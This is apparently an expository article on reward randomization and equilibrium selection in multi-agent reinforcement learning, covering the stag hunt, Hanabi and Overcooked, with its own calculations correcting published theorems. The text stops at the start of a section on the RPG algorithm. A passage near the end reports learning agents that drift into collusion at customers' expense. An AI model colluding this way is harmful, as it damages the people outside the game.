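# Reward randomization and the discovery of multiple equilibria in multi-agent games

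## Games with several equilibria, and how agents are trained to play them

Reward randomization is a technique in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Many games have several equilibria, or stable ways for everyone to play, and agents tend to settle into one of them, sometimes a poor one. In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) proposed training separate groups of agents in copies of a game with randomly altered rewards, then trying out what they learned in the original game. The method belongs to a wider literature on why agents that learn the same game separately come to play it differently, and what happens when such agents meet.

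Hanabi is a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve agents to play it, all with the same learning method. An agent scored 23.97 on average with the partner from its own training, but 2.52 when paired with one of the other eleven agents. In one of the bad pairings, the two agents interpret a particular colour hint differently, though either interpretation would work if both used it. The first agent uses the hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner takes it to mean "play your second card".

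The collapse to 2.52 probably shows how bad the mismatch can get rather than the usual result. The twelve agents used four different network designs, three agents to each, so chance alone does not explain the differences between them. Hu and colleagues also report a related agent that scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training, although they had picked that agent for its good scores with others.

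### Policies, rewards and training runs

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network that turns an observation into a probability for each possible action. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase its average total reward per game.

Policy gradient is the family of learning methods that matters most here. The agent plays a batch of games with its current policy. The training program uses the results to estimate, for each adjustable number in the network, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have brought more reward. It then moves all the numbers a small step in the better direction, and the agent plays another batch. Training improves the policy from wherever it starts, but these small steps will generally not reach a much better policy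 if the policies in between are worse. The starting point depends on the training seed, the number that sets the computer's random choices, including the initial values in the network. Two training runs with the same code but different seeds can therefore end with different policies.

In self-play, the learning process controls every player, so an agent only plays with copies of itself or a partner that learns alongside it. Its self-play score is what it earns in those games. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. Hu and colleagues treat cross-play as a quick first test of whether an agent could work with people, because if agents from two runs of the same method cannot cooperate with each other, they are unlikely to cooperate with anyone else.

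### Best responses and equilibria

Two people walking towards each other in a corridor each have to choose a side. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) uses this example, which fits in a two-by-two table. Suppose each walker gets 1 if they pass and 0 if they collide. Left and right are from each walker's own point of view, and the first number in each cell is walker A's payoff.

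| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a policy that earns the most possible against a given partner policy. If B keeps left, A's best response is to keep left. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. Written out for two players, with $R_1$ as the first player's reward, the pair $(a_1^*, a_2^*)$ is an equilibrium if

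$$R_1(a_1^*, a_2^*) \ge R_1(a_1', a_2^*) \quad \text{for every alternative } a_1',$$

and the same holds for the second player. Both walkers keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. The definition considers only one player changing at a time. It allows for an equilibrium that everyone would be glad to leave together, and this is exactly the trouble in the stag hunt below. Equilibria matter for training because they are where learning can stop. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, note that if agents that each learn for themselves settle on fixed strategies, those strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

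In a two-player zero-sum game such as chess or two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss, it hardly matters which equilibrium a program finds. As Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Hanabi Challenge*, the equilibria of these games are interchangeable, so the two players can follow different ones without either doing worse. Any equilibrium therefore gives a player a worst-case guarantee. The equilibria in the corridor example are not interchangeable, because the walkers collide if they follow different ones.

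A partner's error also lowers a program's score, while an opponent's error does not. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the program plans for a perfect opponent and expects 3 points, but the human makes a mistake and the program gets 7. In the cooperative tree, the program plans for a perfect partner and expects 8 points, but the human makes a mistake and the program gets 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

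The corridor, Hanabi and Overcooked are common-payoff games, in which all players receive the same reward in any given outcome. In a mixed-motive game, each player has its own reward, and the players' interests only partly overlap. They may still agree about which equilibrium is best, as in the stag hunt, or disagree, like a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different shows.

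### The stag hunt

The stag hunt goes back to a story by Rousseau. Hunters are tracking a stag, which no one can catch alone, when a hare runs past. Each must decide whether to keep hunting the stag or take the hare. With two hunters, each receives *a* if both hunt the stag, *b* for taking the hare while the other hunts the stag, *c* for hunting the stag alone, and *d* if both take hares. The game is a stag hunt when $a > b \ge d > c$. Tang and colleagues use the example values $a=4$, $b=3$, $c=-10$, $d=1$.

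| | Partner hunts stag | Partner takes hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | a, a (4, 4) | c, b (−10, 3) |
| Take hare | b, c (3, −10) | d, d (1, 1) |

If both players hunt the stag, each gets 4, and a player who switches to the hare gets 3. If both take hares, each gets 1, and a player who switches to the stag gets −10. Neither player gains by switching alone in either case, so both outcomes are equilibria, but the first pays each player four times as much. In a third equilibrium, both players choose at random with finely balanced odds. Peysakhovich and Lerer set it aside because the slightest change in what either player expects moves them away from it.

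The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, since it pays every player more. The hare equilibrium is risk-dominant, which means that taking the hare is the safer choice for a player who has no idea what the other will do. Let *p* be the probability that the partner hunts the stag. Hunting earns $pa + (1-p)c$ on average and the hare earns $pb + (1-p)d$, and the two are equal at

$$p^* = \frac{d-c}{(a-b)+(d-c)} = \frac{11}{1+11} \approx 0.92.$$

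A player should hunt the stag only if at least 92% sure that the partner will too. If the partner is equally likely to hunt or not, hunting earns −3 on average and choosing the hare earns 2. In general, hunting is risk-dominant when the threshold $p^*$ is below one half, and choosing the hare is risk-dominant when $p^*$ is above one half. (A footnote in Peysakhovich and Lerer reverses this condition, but the rest of their argument agrees with the one given here.) The threshold also affects each equilibrium's basin of attraction, the set of starting policies from which learning ends at that equilibrium.

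Which equilibrium is safer depends largely on *c*, the abandoned hunter's payoff, which the story leaves open. In the version told in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, she ends up with neither deer nor hare. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's version, the stag gores her. If going home with nothing counts as 0 and the other three payoffs stay the same, $p^*$ is one half and the two equilibria are equally safe. If *c* is −10, hunting hare is much safer. Yet both versions have the same equilibria, with the same payoffs.

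### Hanabi

Hanabi is a game for two to five players with a deck of 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's hand except their own. On their turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out all the cards of that kind in another player's hand. Each hint uses one of eight information tokens, and discarding a card recovers one. If a player plays a card that does not come next in its stack, the team loses one of its three lives. The team scores one point per card in the stacks, but under the published rules it scores 0 if it loses all its lives. Papers differ on that last rule. Hu and colleagues, in their games with human players,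 let a team that lost all its lives keep its points.

The tokens are deliberately scarce. Bard and colleagues count at most 29 hints in a game: eight from the start, up to 17 recovered through discards and up to four as a bonus for finished stacks. That is too few to tell everyone the colour and rank of all the cards they need to play, so good teams use hints to convey more than their literal content. Among people, "this card is red" may well mean "play it", since the listener assumes nobody would use a token on it otherwise. Learning agents can attach nearly any extra meaning to nearly any hint, provided that the partner learns to read it the same way. Such an agreement is a convention. It is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it works only if the partner follows it too.

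Hanabi therefore has many equilibria mostly because its signals are arbitrary. Colours are interchangeable under the rules, so if a scheme uses blue for one message and red for another, swapping the colours gives a different scheme with the same score. Hanabi also has bad equilibria. If nobody puts information into their hints and nobody pays attention to hints, no player gains by starting to do either alone.

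How much of this variety appears in trained agents depends on the learner. Bard and colleagues ran one algorithm many times and found that agents with similar scores learned quite different conventions. One agent used colour hints to mark the partner's fourth card as likely safe to discard, while another used them to show the partner which card to play. The best of these agents scored 20 or more in two-player games with themselves, but some of them scored practically nothing when paired with any of the others. A second algorithm, used in an agent that remembered only the last action, reached much the same policy on every run. Bard and colleagues suspect that the short memory and similar starting conditions for learning explain this consistency.

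### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues built a test environment based on a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid, and unlike Hanabi players, both can see everything. At each time step, a cook moves in one of four directions, stands still or interacts with whatever is in front of it. To make soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot and let them cook for 20 time steps. A cook then puts the soup in a dish and carries it to the serving area. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points.

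Strategies in Overcooked vary mostly in how the cooks divide the work: who fetches onions, who serves, and which way round the kitchen each cook walks. How much they can vary depends on the layout. The five original layouts remain a standard test, for instance in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026). In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents that differed only in their random seed and scored them in self-play and cross-play on each layout.

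| Layout | What it asks of the cooks | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap | Gap after varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Not colliding in a tight space | 259 | 257 | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Taking the jobs that suit one's side of the kitchen | 278 | 278 | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | Getting round a ring without blocking each other | 214 | 96 | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | Working jointly, as neither can serve a soup alone | 199 | 138 | 61 | 8 |
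| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter to save a long walk | 163 | 59 | 104 | 44 |

The last column suggests that the large gaps come at least partly from unfamiliar situations, not just from clashes between conventions. For this column, Gessler and colleagues collected kitchen situations from games between different agents and trained each agent from those starting points, still only with itself. The agents had no chance to agree on anything with each other, yet the gap shrank in the three layouts that had a sizeable one. Gessler and colleagues conclude that failures in Overcooked come largely from agents reaching situations they have never seen. This looks right for Forced Coordination but seems a bit strong for Coordination Ring, where 71 of the original 118 points remain and where they themselves suspect there are two equally good strategies.

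Agents can also differ in which dish they cook when a kitchen offers more than one recipe. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) added a layout called Distant Tomato, which has orders for both onion soup and tomato soup but places the tomatoes further away. Every training partner they produced by self-play cooked only onions, and so did the agent that learned from those partners. When teamed with a person who was cooking tomatoes, the agent put onions in the same pot and spoiled the soup. Because the two dishes differ in value, this case looks more like a stag hunt than like Hanabi's colour signals. But Yu and colleagues describe tomato soup only as a suboptimal strategy, and they do not show that two cooks making it would be in equilibrium.

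### Playing with strangers

The agents in these cross-play tests fail at zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with a partner they never met in training. Hu and colleagues, who formalised the problem, imagine designers who build agents separately, such as rival makers of self-driving cars. The designers can agree beforehand on a learning method but not on the policies it produces. Hu and colleagues distinguish this from ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent joins an existing group and learns about its teammates as they play. For ad hoc teamwork in Hanabi, Bard and colleagues suggest first letting the newcomer see ten games between its future teammates. Hu and colleagues' strict version of zero-shot coordination requires the partner, too, to come from a method designed for playing with strangers. Later authors use the term more loosely. Strouse and colleagues treat it as a synonym for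 ad hoc teamwork and include human partners, who need not have prepared to play with strangers.

This raises three questions. The first is how to find the equilibria that ordinary training misses, such as the stag equilibrium when hunting the stag alone is penalized. The second is whether finding them helps an agent play with unfamiliar partners. An agent may know a dozen conventions and still meet a partner who follows another, or it may fail because it has never seen an onion left on a particular counter. The third, which applies to single systems as much as teams, is whether distinct equilibria resemble the distinct goals that a system might learn from the same training reward.

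## The stag hunt: why learning misses the better equilibrium and how random payoffs find it

In a stag hunt with a harsh penalty for hunting the stag alone, two agents that start out unsure of each other usually both learn to take the hare. Tang and colleagues prove this for the simplest version of the game. They also prove that training in copies of the game with random payoffs will almost certainly find the stag equilibrium within about ten tries. The short algebra behind both results shows that the problem is worse than the first theorem suggests and that the second theorem needs a small correction.

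### The policy gradient for two hunters

Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the probabilities that the two players hunt the stag. The game lasts only one move, so this probability is a player's entire policy. With the payoffs *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* defined earlier, player 1 earns on average

$$U_1 = \theta_1\,\bigl[\theta_2 a + (1-\theta_2)c\bigr] + (1-\theta_1)\,\bigl[\theta_2 b + (1-\theta_2)d\bigr].$$

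The first bracket is the average payoff from hunting, and the second is the average payoff from taking the hare.

Player 1's policy gradient is the rate at which this average changes as player 1 hunts more often, while player 2's policy stays the same:

$$\frac{\partial U_1}{\partial \theta_1} = (a-b)\,\theta_2 - (d-c)(1-\theta_2) = K(\theta_2 - \theta^*),$$

where $K = (a-b)+(d-c)$ and $\theta^* = (d-c)/K$ is the threshold $p^*$ from the introduction to the stag hunt.

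Here $a-b$ is what a player gains by hunting instead of taking the hare if the partner hunts, and $d-c$ is what the player loses by hunting if the partner does not. Player 1's gradient depends only on player 2's probability of hunting. Player 1 learns to hunt more often if that probability is above $\theta^*$ and less often if it is below. Likewise, player 2's gradient is $K(\theta_1-\theta^*)$.

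With the example payoffs (4, 3, −10 and 1), $K$ is 12 and $\theta^*$ is about 0.917. If both players start by hunting with probability 0.5, each has a gradient of 12 × (0.5 − 0.917) = −5, so both hunt less often. That gives each even less reason to hunt at the next step, and both probabilities fall to zero. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe the same spiral in terms of beliefs, where a little doubt about the partner makes an agent play safe, which gives the partner more reason for doubt.

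### How often plain learning reaches the stag

The outcome therefore depends on where training starts. Tang and colleagues assume that each player's starting probability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. They write $a-b=\epsilon(d-c)$, with $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, so a small $\epsilon$ means that hunting risks a lot to gain a little. Their Theorem 1 puts an upper limit on the chance that policy gradient reaches the stag equilibrium:

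$$P(\text{stag}) \le \frac{2\epsilon+\epsilon^2}{1+2\epsilon+\epsilon^2}.$$

The proof uses the case where both players start out hunting less often than $\theta^*$. Both gradients are then negative and stay negative, so both players keep hunting less. A run can therefore succeed only if at least one player starts above $\theta^*$. This happens with probability $1-(\theta^*)^2$, which equals the fraction above because $\theta^*=1/(1+\epsilon)$.

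One player above the threshold is often not enough, though, so the true chance is lower. The exact figure for very small gradient steps is not in the paper, but it follows from adding and subtracting the two gradients (own calculation):

$$\frac{d}{dt}(\theta_1+\theta_2) = K(\theta_1+\theta_2-2\theta^*), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}(\theta_1-\theta_2) = -K(\theta_1-\theta_2).$$

As the players learn, the difference between them shrinks and their sum moves away from $2\theta^*$. They reach the stag equilibrium if $\theta_1+\theta_2$ starts above $2\theta^*$, and the hare equilibrium if it starts below. The limits at 0 and 1 do not interfere, because while one player is above the threshold and the other below it, the higher probability falls and the lower one rises. This settles the case where only one player starts above the threshold, which Peysakhovich and Lerer leave open, noting that the outcome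 depends on the learning rule.

If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two axes of a unit square, the successful starts form the stag equilibrium's basin of attraction. For $\theta^*$ of at least one half, this is a triangle in one corner, with area

$$P(\text{stag}) = 2(1-\theta^*)^2.$$

The table compares this with the limit from Theorem 1, for *a* = 4, *b* = 3 and *d* = 1.

| Payoff for hunting alone (*c*) | Threshold $\theta^*$ | Limit from Theorem 1 | Exact chance (own calculation) | Average number of starts per success |
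|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.857 | 0.265 | 0.041 | about 25 |
| −10 | 0.917 | 0.160 | 0.014 | 72 |
| −20 | 0.955 | 0.089 | 0.004 | 242 |
| −50 | 0.981 | 0.038 | 0.0007 | about 1,350 |
| −100 | 0.990 | 0.020 | 0.0002 | about 5,200 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that a fixed chance of success requires at least on the order of $1/\epsilon$ restarts. This lower bound is correct, but each restart succeeds with probability exactly $2\epsilon^2/(1+\epsilon)^2$, so the number needed grows as $1/\epsilon^2$.

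The exact formula applies to agents that adjust their probabilities directly. A neural network instead adjusts parameters from which it computes the probabilities, and the probabilities usually change slowly near 0 and 1. A player who starts out hunting almost every time may therefore keep hunting long enough for an undecided partner to follow, which would enlarge the basin. The limit in Theorem 1 holds more generally, for any learning rule that moves each player in the direction of its gradient, however fast or slowly.

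Tang and colleagues also tested this with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy gradient method that restricts how much a policy can change in one update. They used the payoffs from the table with *c* at −5, −20, −50 and −100, and ten seeds for each value. The agents rarely reached the stag equilibrium, and did so less often as *c* decreased. Tang and colleagues plot how often the agents hunted over about 2,000 episodes, but don't report how many runs succeeded. Even with those counts, ten runs would be too few to distinguish a success rate of 1 in 240 from 1 in 5,000.

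The PPO agents' task also differed from the one in the theorem. They played ten rounds in a row, and each agent saw what both had done in the previous round. Their networks probably also started near even odds, as untrained networks tend to, rather than at a random point between 0 and 1, as the theorem assumes. If so, the theorem's assumption makes the stag easier to reach than it was for these agents, since plain gradient steps from exactly even odds lead to the hare whenever $\theta^*$ is above one half.

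With milder payoffs, the stag equilibrium is much easier to find. In *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025), three learning algorithms reached it in all 30 runs of a stag hunt with *a* = 5, *b* = 3, *c* = 0 and *d* = 2, though the others tested did not reach it consistently. The threshold for these payoffs is exactly one half, so even plain gradient steps would succeed from half of all starting points, although the paper describes the payoffs as high-risk.

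### Drawing the payoffs at random

The obvious remedy is to restart training from many different policies. Reward randomization changes the payoffs instead. Tang and colleagues draw *N* new sets of values for *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, train a pair of agents on each set, and keep the pair that scores best in the original game. Their Theorem 2 applies to any stag hunt. If each new payoff is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the starting policies are random as before, at least one of the *N* pairs plays the stag equilibrium with probability at least

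$$1-0.6^N.$$

The original payoffs do not appear in this formula because the agents never train on them. The designer uses them only to compare the trained pairs, so the search works the same way whether the penalty for hunting alone is 5 points or 100.

A check by cases shows that the constant 0.6 is slightly too low (own calculation). Four random payoffs need not form a stag hunt. The type of game depends on the signs of $a-b$ and $d-c$. Each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the two are independent, so each of the four possible games has probability 1/4.

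| Type of game | $a-b$ | $d-c$ | Where learning ends | Chance that both hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag dominant: hunting is better whatever the partner does | positive | negative | Both hunt | 1 |
| Hare dominant: the hare is better whatever the partner does | negative | positive | Both take the hare | 0 |
| Coordination: it is better to match the partner | positive | positive | Both hunt or both take the hare | 1/2 |
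| Anti-coordination: it is better to do the opposite | negative | negative | One hunts and the other takes the hare | 0 |

The chance of one half for coordination games follows from symmetry. Swapping the labels "stag" and "hare" gives an equally likely set of payoffs and starting policies, so the two outcomes are equally likely. One draw therefore succeeds with probability 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. The chance that all *N* draws fail is $0.625^N$, so the 0.6 in the theorem should be 0.625.

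Tang and colleagues wrongly assume that a run can fail only if at least one player's gradient is negative at the start. The probability of such a start is 0.591, so their figure of 0.6 is a valid upper limit for it. But in an anti-coordination game, a run can also fail when both gradients start out positive. Suppose both players rarely hunt at first. Each gains from hunting more, so both probabilities rise. Soon one player hunts so often that the other is better off with the hare, and their probabilities diverge until only one of them hunts.

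The proof counts these draws, about 8% of the total, as successes. It also leaves out about 4.5% of all draws that do succeed, which are coordination games where one player starts below the threshold but the other pulls it above. It therefore gives a success rate of 0.409 per draw instead of the correct 0.375.

The theorem's conclusion still holds after the correction. Ten draws are enough for a 99% chance of success with either constant. By the exact formula above, restarting plain policy gradient in the original game would take about 110 runs for the same chance when *c* is −5, and about 1,100 when *c* is −20.

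However, two thirds of the successes come from games in which hunting is the dominant choice, so the agents have no coordination problem to solve. They hunt because the altered payoffs reward it whatever the partner does, and the designer then discovers that hunting together also gives a high payoff in the original game. Each player has only two actions, so the designer could have found this out by scoring the four possible pairs of actions directly. Theorem 2 shows that the risk in the original game need not slow the search, but it is weak evidence about larger games, where nobody can list all the joint policies and a random reward may not lead to any useful behaviour. The support for the method in those games comes from experiments.

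If a pair that learned to hunt under other payoffs goes on learning in the original game, it will keep hunting only if its average hunting probability is above $\theta^*$. At *c* = −5, 86% is enough. At *c* = −100, two agents that each hunt 98% of the time would drift back to the hare, because the threshold is 99%. Even a little randomness left in the policies could therefore return the pair to the worse equilibrium.

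### Agents that value each other's payoff

One way to alter the payoffs is to let the agents share them. Peysakhovich and Lerer define a prosocial agent as one that maximizes

$$(1-\alpha)R_i + \alpha R_j,$$

where $R_i$ is its own payoff and $R_j$ its partner's. An agent with $\alpha=0$ is selfish, one with $\alpha=0.5$ values both payoffs equally, and one with $\alpha=1$ cares only about its partner. Tang and colleagues regard this kind of sharing as a special case of reward randomization, since it amounts to one particular altered game that the designer picks by hand. With the example payoffs and $\alpha=0.5$, both players receive −3.5 if only one of them hunts, instead of −10 for the hunter and 3 for the other.

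Sharing makes hunting less risky because a lone hunter's loss comes with a gain for the partner. The threshold for an agent with prosociality $\alpha$ is

$$\theta^*(\alpha) = \frac{(d-c)-\alpha(b-c)}{(a-b)+(d-c)}.$$

The threshold falls as $\alpha$ rises, so the stag equilibrium's basin grows as either player becomes more prosocial. This is the core of Peysakhovich and Lerer's Theorem 1. Once $\alpha$ exceeds $(d-c)/(b-c)$ for either player, that player is better off hunting no matter what the other does, and the other learns to follow. In the example, $\alpha$ must exceed 11/13, or about 0.85, which means valuing the partner's payoff more than five times as much as one's own. Peysakhovich and Lerer advise against going above 0.5, because such an agent may accept a loss that is larger than its partner's gain. At 0.5, sharing often greatly improves the odds of reaching the stag equilibrium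 but does not guarantee it.

They tested this by training pairs of agents with *a* = 2, *b* = *d* = 1 and various values of *c*. Making only one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, which is useful to a designer who controls just one of them.

This result seems to hold only for mild penalties, judging by the exact basin (own calculation, again for small steps and random starts). At *c* = 0, the chance of reaching the stag equilibrium is 0.50 with no prosocial agents, 0.72 with one and 0.88 with two. At *c* = −5, the chances are 0.04, 0.26 and 0.63, so one prosocial agent raises the chance by well under half as much as two do. Peysakhovich and Lerer's agents used a different policy parameterization and an optimizer that rescales each step, so their numbers need not match these.

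In larger groups, the benefit depends on who plays with whom. Peysakhovich and Lerer put five agents on a network, where each agent chose a single action for its games with all its neighbours. On a star-shaped network, with one agent in the centre and the others connected only to it, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone hunted. When every agent was connected to every other, one prosocial agent made little difference.

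Prosociality failed in the weak-link game. Each of five players chooses an effort level $e_i$ from 0 to 5 and receives $A\min_j(e_j)-e_i$, so the lowest effort limits everyone's payoff. Any effort level is an equilibrium if all five choose it, and the highest level gives the best payoff. Even with five prosocial agents and a large multiplier *A*, the group coordinated poorly on the best equilibrium. The likely reason is that a player who tries harder than the rest lowers their own payoff without raising anyone else's, so caring about the others gives them no reason to do it. In the stag hunt, by contrast, a player who hunts the stag alone leaves their partner to eat the hare undisturbed, which a prosocial hunter values.

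### Mistakes, risk and experimentation

Economists were studying which equilibrium a learning population ends up in, a question they call equilibrium selection, long before anyone trained neural networks on stag hunts. In 1993, Kandori, Mailath and Rob studied populations whose members occasionally make mistakes. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) describes the basic set-up. Members meet at random to play the game. One at a time, they reconsider their action and choose whichever works best against the current mix of players, except that very rarely they choose the worse action by mistake.

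In a population of 100 with the example payoffs, if everyone hunts the stag, nine mistakes in quick succession lower the share of hunters to 91%. This is below the threshold of 91.7%, so the rest switch to the hare too. If everyone takes hares, moving the population the other way requires 92 such mistakes. The rarer mistakes are, the more lopsided the odds become, and in the limit the population spends practically all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium, even though the stag equilibrium has the higher payoff.

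Reinforcement learners that never stop exploring are in a similar position, since each has a partner that sometimes acts at random. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example with one equilibrium worth 4 and another worth 3, in which independent learners settle on the one worth 3 because a partner's mistakes lower its payoff less. More data or a larger network would not help, according to the paper, because the agents are already solving their learning problem correctly. The remedies it lists change how agents judge their options. For example, agents can start with overly optimistic estimates, or leniently disregard some of the low payoffs that a partner's early mistakes cause.

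Mohammadi and colleagues reach the stag equilibrium by changing the agents' attitude to risk. Their agents do not compare average payoffs. They value an uncertain payoff *R* at

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right],$$

which gives extra weight to good outcomes if $\beta$ is positive and to bad outcomes if it is negative. In a single population that makes rare mistakes, raising $\beta$ far enough moves the long-run outcome from the safe equilibrium to the one that pays more. With the example payoffs, the switch happens at a $\beta$ of about 0.38 (own calculation). This is a considerable appetite for risk. Such an agent values an even gamble between 4 and −10 at about 2.2, although the gamble loses 3 on average.

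*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports the same pattern in another version of the stag hunt. The less risk-averse agents converged on the stag and earned team returns near 60, while the most risk-averse ones converged on the hare and earned about 20. When the experimenters disturbed the partner's behaviour, the stag hunters' returns dropped sharply, while the hare hunters' barely changed. An agent that will meet unreliable partners may therefore have good reason to prefer the hare.

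Whether experimentation favours the hare also depends on who experiments most. In the population model, everyone makes mistakes at the same rate. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, analyse agents that experiment more when they earn less. Each agent forms a belief about how the others play, responds to it almost optimally, and checks it against their actual play. If the belief fails the check, the agent draws a new one at random. Even if the belief passes, the agent sometimes draws a new one, more often the lower its payoff.

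Under suitable conditions, such agents spend nearly all their time close to equilibria in which the worst-off player does as well as possible. In the stag hunt, that would be the stag equilibrium, where the worst-off player gets 4 instead of 1. Players who all hunt hare are dissatisfied and keep trying other actions, while players who succeed at hunting stag mostly continue to hunt it.

An equilibrium that is better for every player can still be worse for people outside the game. Wang and Wu apply their result to firms that repeatedly decide how much to produce. If the firms are patient enough and can observe each other well enough, every long-run outcome gives each firm more than its competitive profit. The firms collude at their customers' expense, although nobody designed them to maximize joint profits.

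Another approach makes each agent account for its partner's learning. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026), the agents use Meta-MAPG, an algorithm that adds two corrections to the ordinary policy gradient. The own-learning correction accounts for how an agent's current policy affects its own later updates, and the peer-learning correction accounts for how that policy affects its partner's updates. The peer-learning correction can therefore lead an agent to hunt more now so that its partner learns to hunt.

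Shcherbinin and colleagues trained agents in a stag hunt from each point of a 21-by-21 grid of starting policies. Ordinary policy gradient reached the stag equilibrium from 27.0% of the starts and Meta-MAPG from 42.6%. In a separate test with 100 seeds, the peer-learning correction alone did as well as the full method (42%), and the own-learning correction alone did no better than ordinary policy gradient (27%). Most of Meta-MAPG's additional successes were along the border between the two equilibria's basins of attraction, where a small shift is enough to change which equilibrium the agents reach.

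The advantage nearly disappeared when Shcherbinin and colleagues moved to neural networks and Overcooked's Forced Coordination layout. Agents with the peer-learning correction had the highest average return, but this came largely from one of 25 seeds, and at least half the runs of every method scored nothing. The researchers call this result fragile.

An algorithm that computes equilibria explicitly still needs a rule for choosing between them. Nash-Q, for example, estimates the payoffs in each situation and then computes an equilibrium from them. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that small errors in those estimates can change which equilibrium Nash-Q picks. The paper's own rule breaks ties in favour of the equilibrium that is best for the worst-off player. Wang and Wu's agents arrive at the same criterion by experimenting.

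### Noise in the payoffs

Game theorists have also studied games with random changes to the payoffs, but most of these changes lead players towards the hare. These changes differ from reward randomization in who knows about them and how long they last.

In a global game, which Carlsson and van Damme introduced in 1993, each player observes the payoffs with a small private error. Suppose that hunting pays an extra amount *x*, whether or not the partner hunts, and the example payoffs otherwise apply. Whatever the partner does, the hare is better if *x* is below −1, and hunting is better if *x* is above 11. Between those values, players who know *x* exactly have two equilibria.

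Now suppose that each player sees only a slightly inaccurate reading of *x*. A player whose reading is just above −1 knows that the partner's reading may be below −1, in which case the partner will certainly take the hare. Hunting is too risky, so this player takes the hare as well. That makes hunting too risky for a player with a slightly higher reading, and so on up the scale. The same reasoning runs downwards from 11, where hunting is certain. For these payoffs, the two chains of reasoning meet at *x* = 5, where hunting and taking the hare are equally good against a partner who is equally likely to do either. The original game has *x* = 0, so both players take the hare. As the errors become very small, each player takes the risk-dominant action.

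This argument depends on some payoffs making one action better whatever the partner does. In a global game, the possibility of such payoffs affects what players do in all the other cases. Reward randomization also draws such payoffs, but each pair of agents trains in only one of the random games and never has to allow for the others. The games that favour the hare produce some useless pairs, which the designer discards, but they cannot affect the pairs that learned to hunt the stag.

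A quantal response equilibrium uses noise that changes with every decision. Tang and colleagues mention it as the closest relative of their idea in game theory. Players choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always, as if a small random amount were added to each payoff every time they chose. With the most common form of noise, at noise level *T*, a player hunts with probability

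$$\theta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-K(\theta-\theta^*)/T}},$$

if both players hunt equally often. When *T* is very large, the players choose at random. As *T* falls, one can follow the solution step by step towards an ordinary equilibrium. With the example payoffs, the hunting probability is about 0.33 at *T* = 10, 0.13 at *T* = 5 and 0.004 at *T* = 2 (own calculation), so the path leads to the hare. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this procedure to pick one of 128 equilibria in a much larger game and finds that it picks the least risky one.

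Reward shaping resembles reward randomization more closely, because the designer deliberately changes the rewards during training. In the potential-based form that Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, the designer assigns a value $\Phi(s)$ to every situation *s*. An agent that moves from *s* to *s'* receives an extra reward of $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, where $\gamma$ is the agent's discount factor. If $\Phi$ is zero at the end of an episode, the discounted extra rewards add up to an amount that depends only on the starting situation. Shaping can therefore guide agents towards promising situations without changing which policies are best responses to each other, so the equilibria stay the same.

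Reward randomization has no such guarantee. A policy that is an equilibrium under random rewards may be a poor choice in the original game, so the designer has to test every pair there. But the designer can change the rewards drastically, even enough to remove the hare equilibrium. Potential-based shaping cannot remove that equilibrium, and in a single-move game it has no effect on the gradient.

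## Reward randomization in games that unfold over time

A single-move stag hunt has only four payoffs to randomize. In a longer game, the reward could depend on every situation and every combination of actions, and agents would learn nothing useful from most random reward functions. Tang and colleagues therefore keep the events the game already rewards and randomize only how many points each is worth. They call the algorithm reward-randomized policy gradient (RPG).

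### The steps of RPG

The designer begins by writing the reward as a weighted sum of events:

$$R_w(s,a_1,a_2;i) = w\cdot\phi(s,a_1,a_2;i).$$

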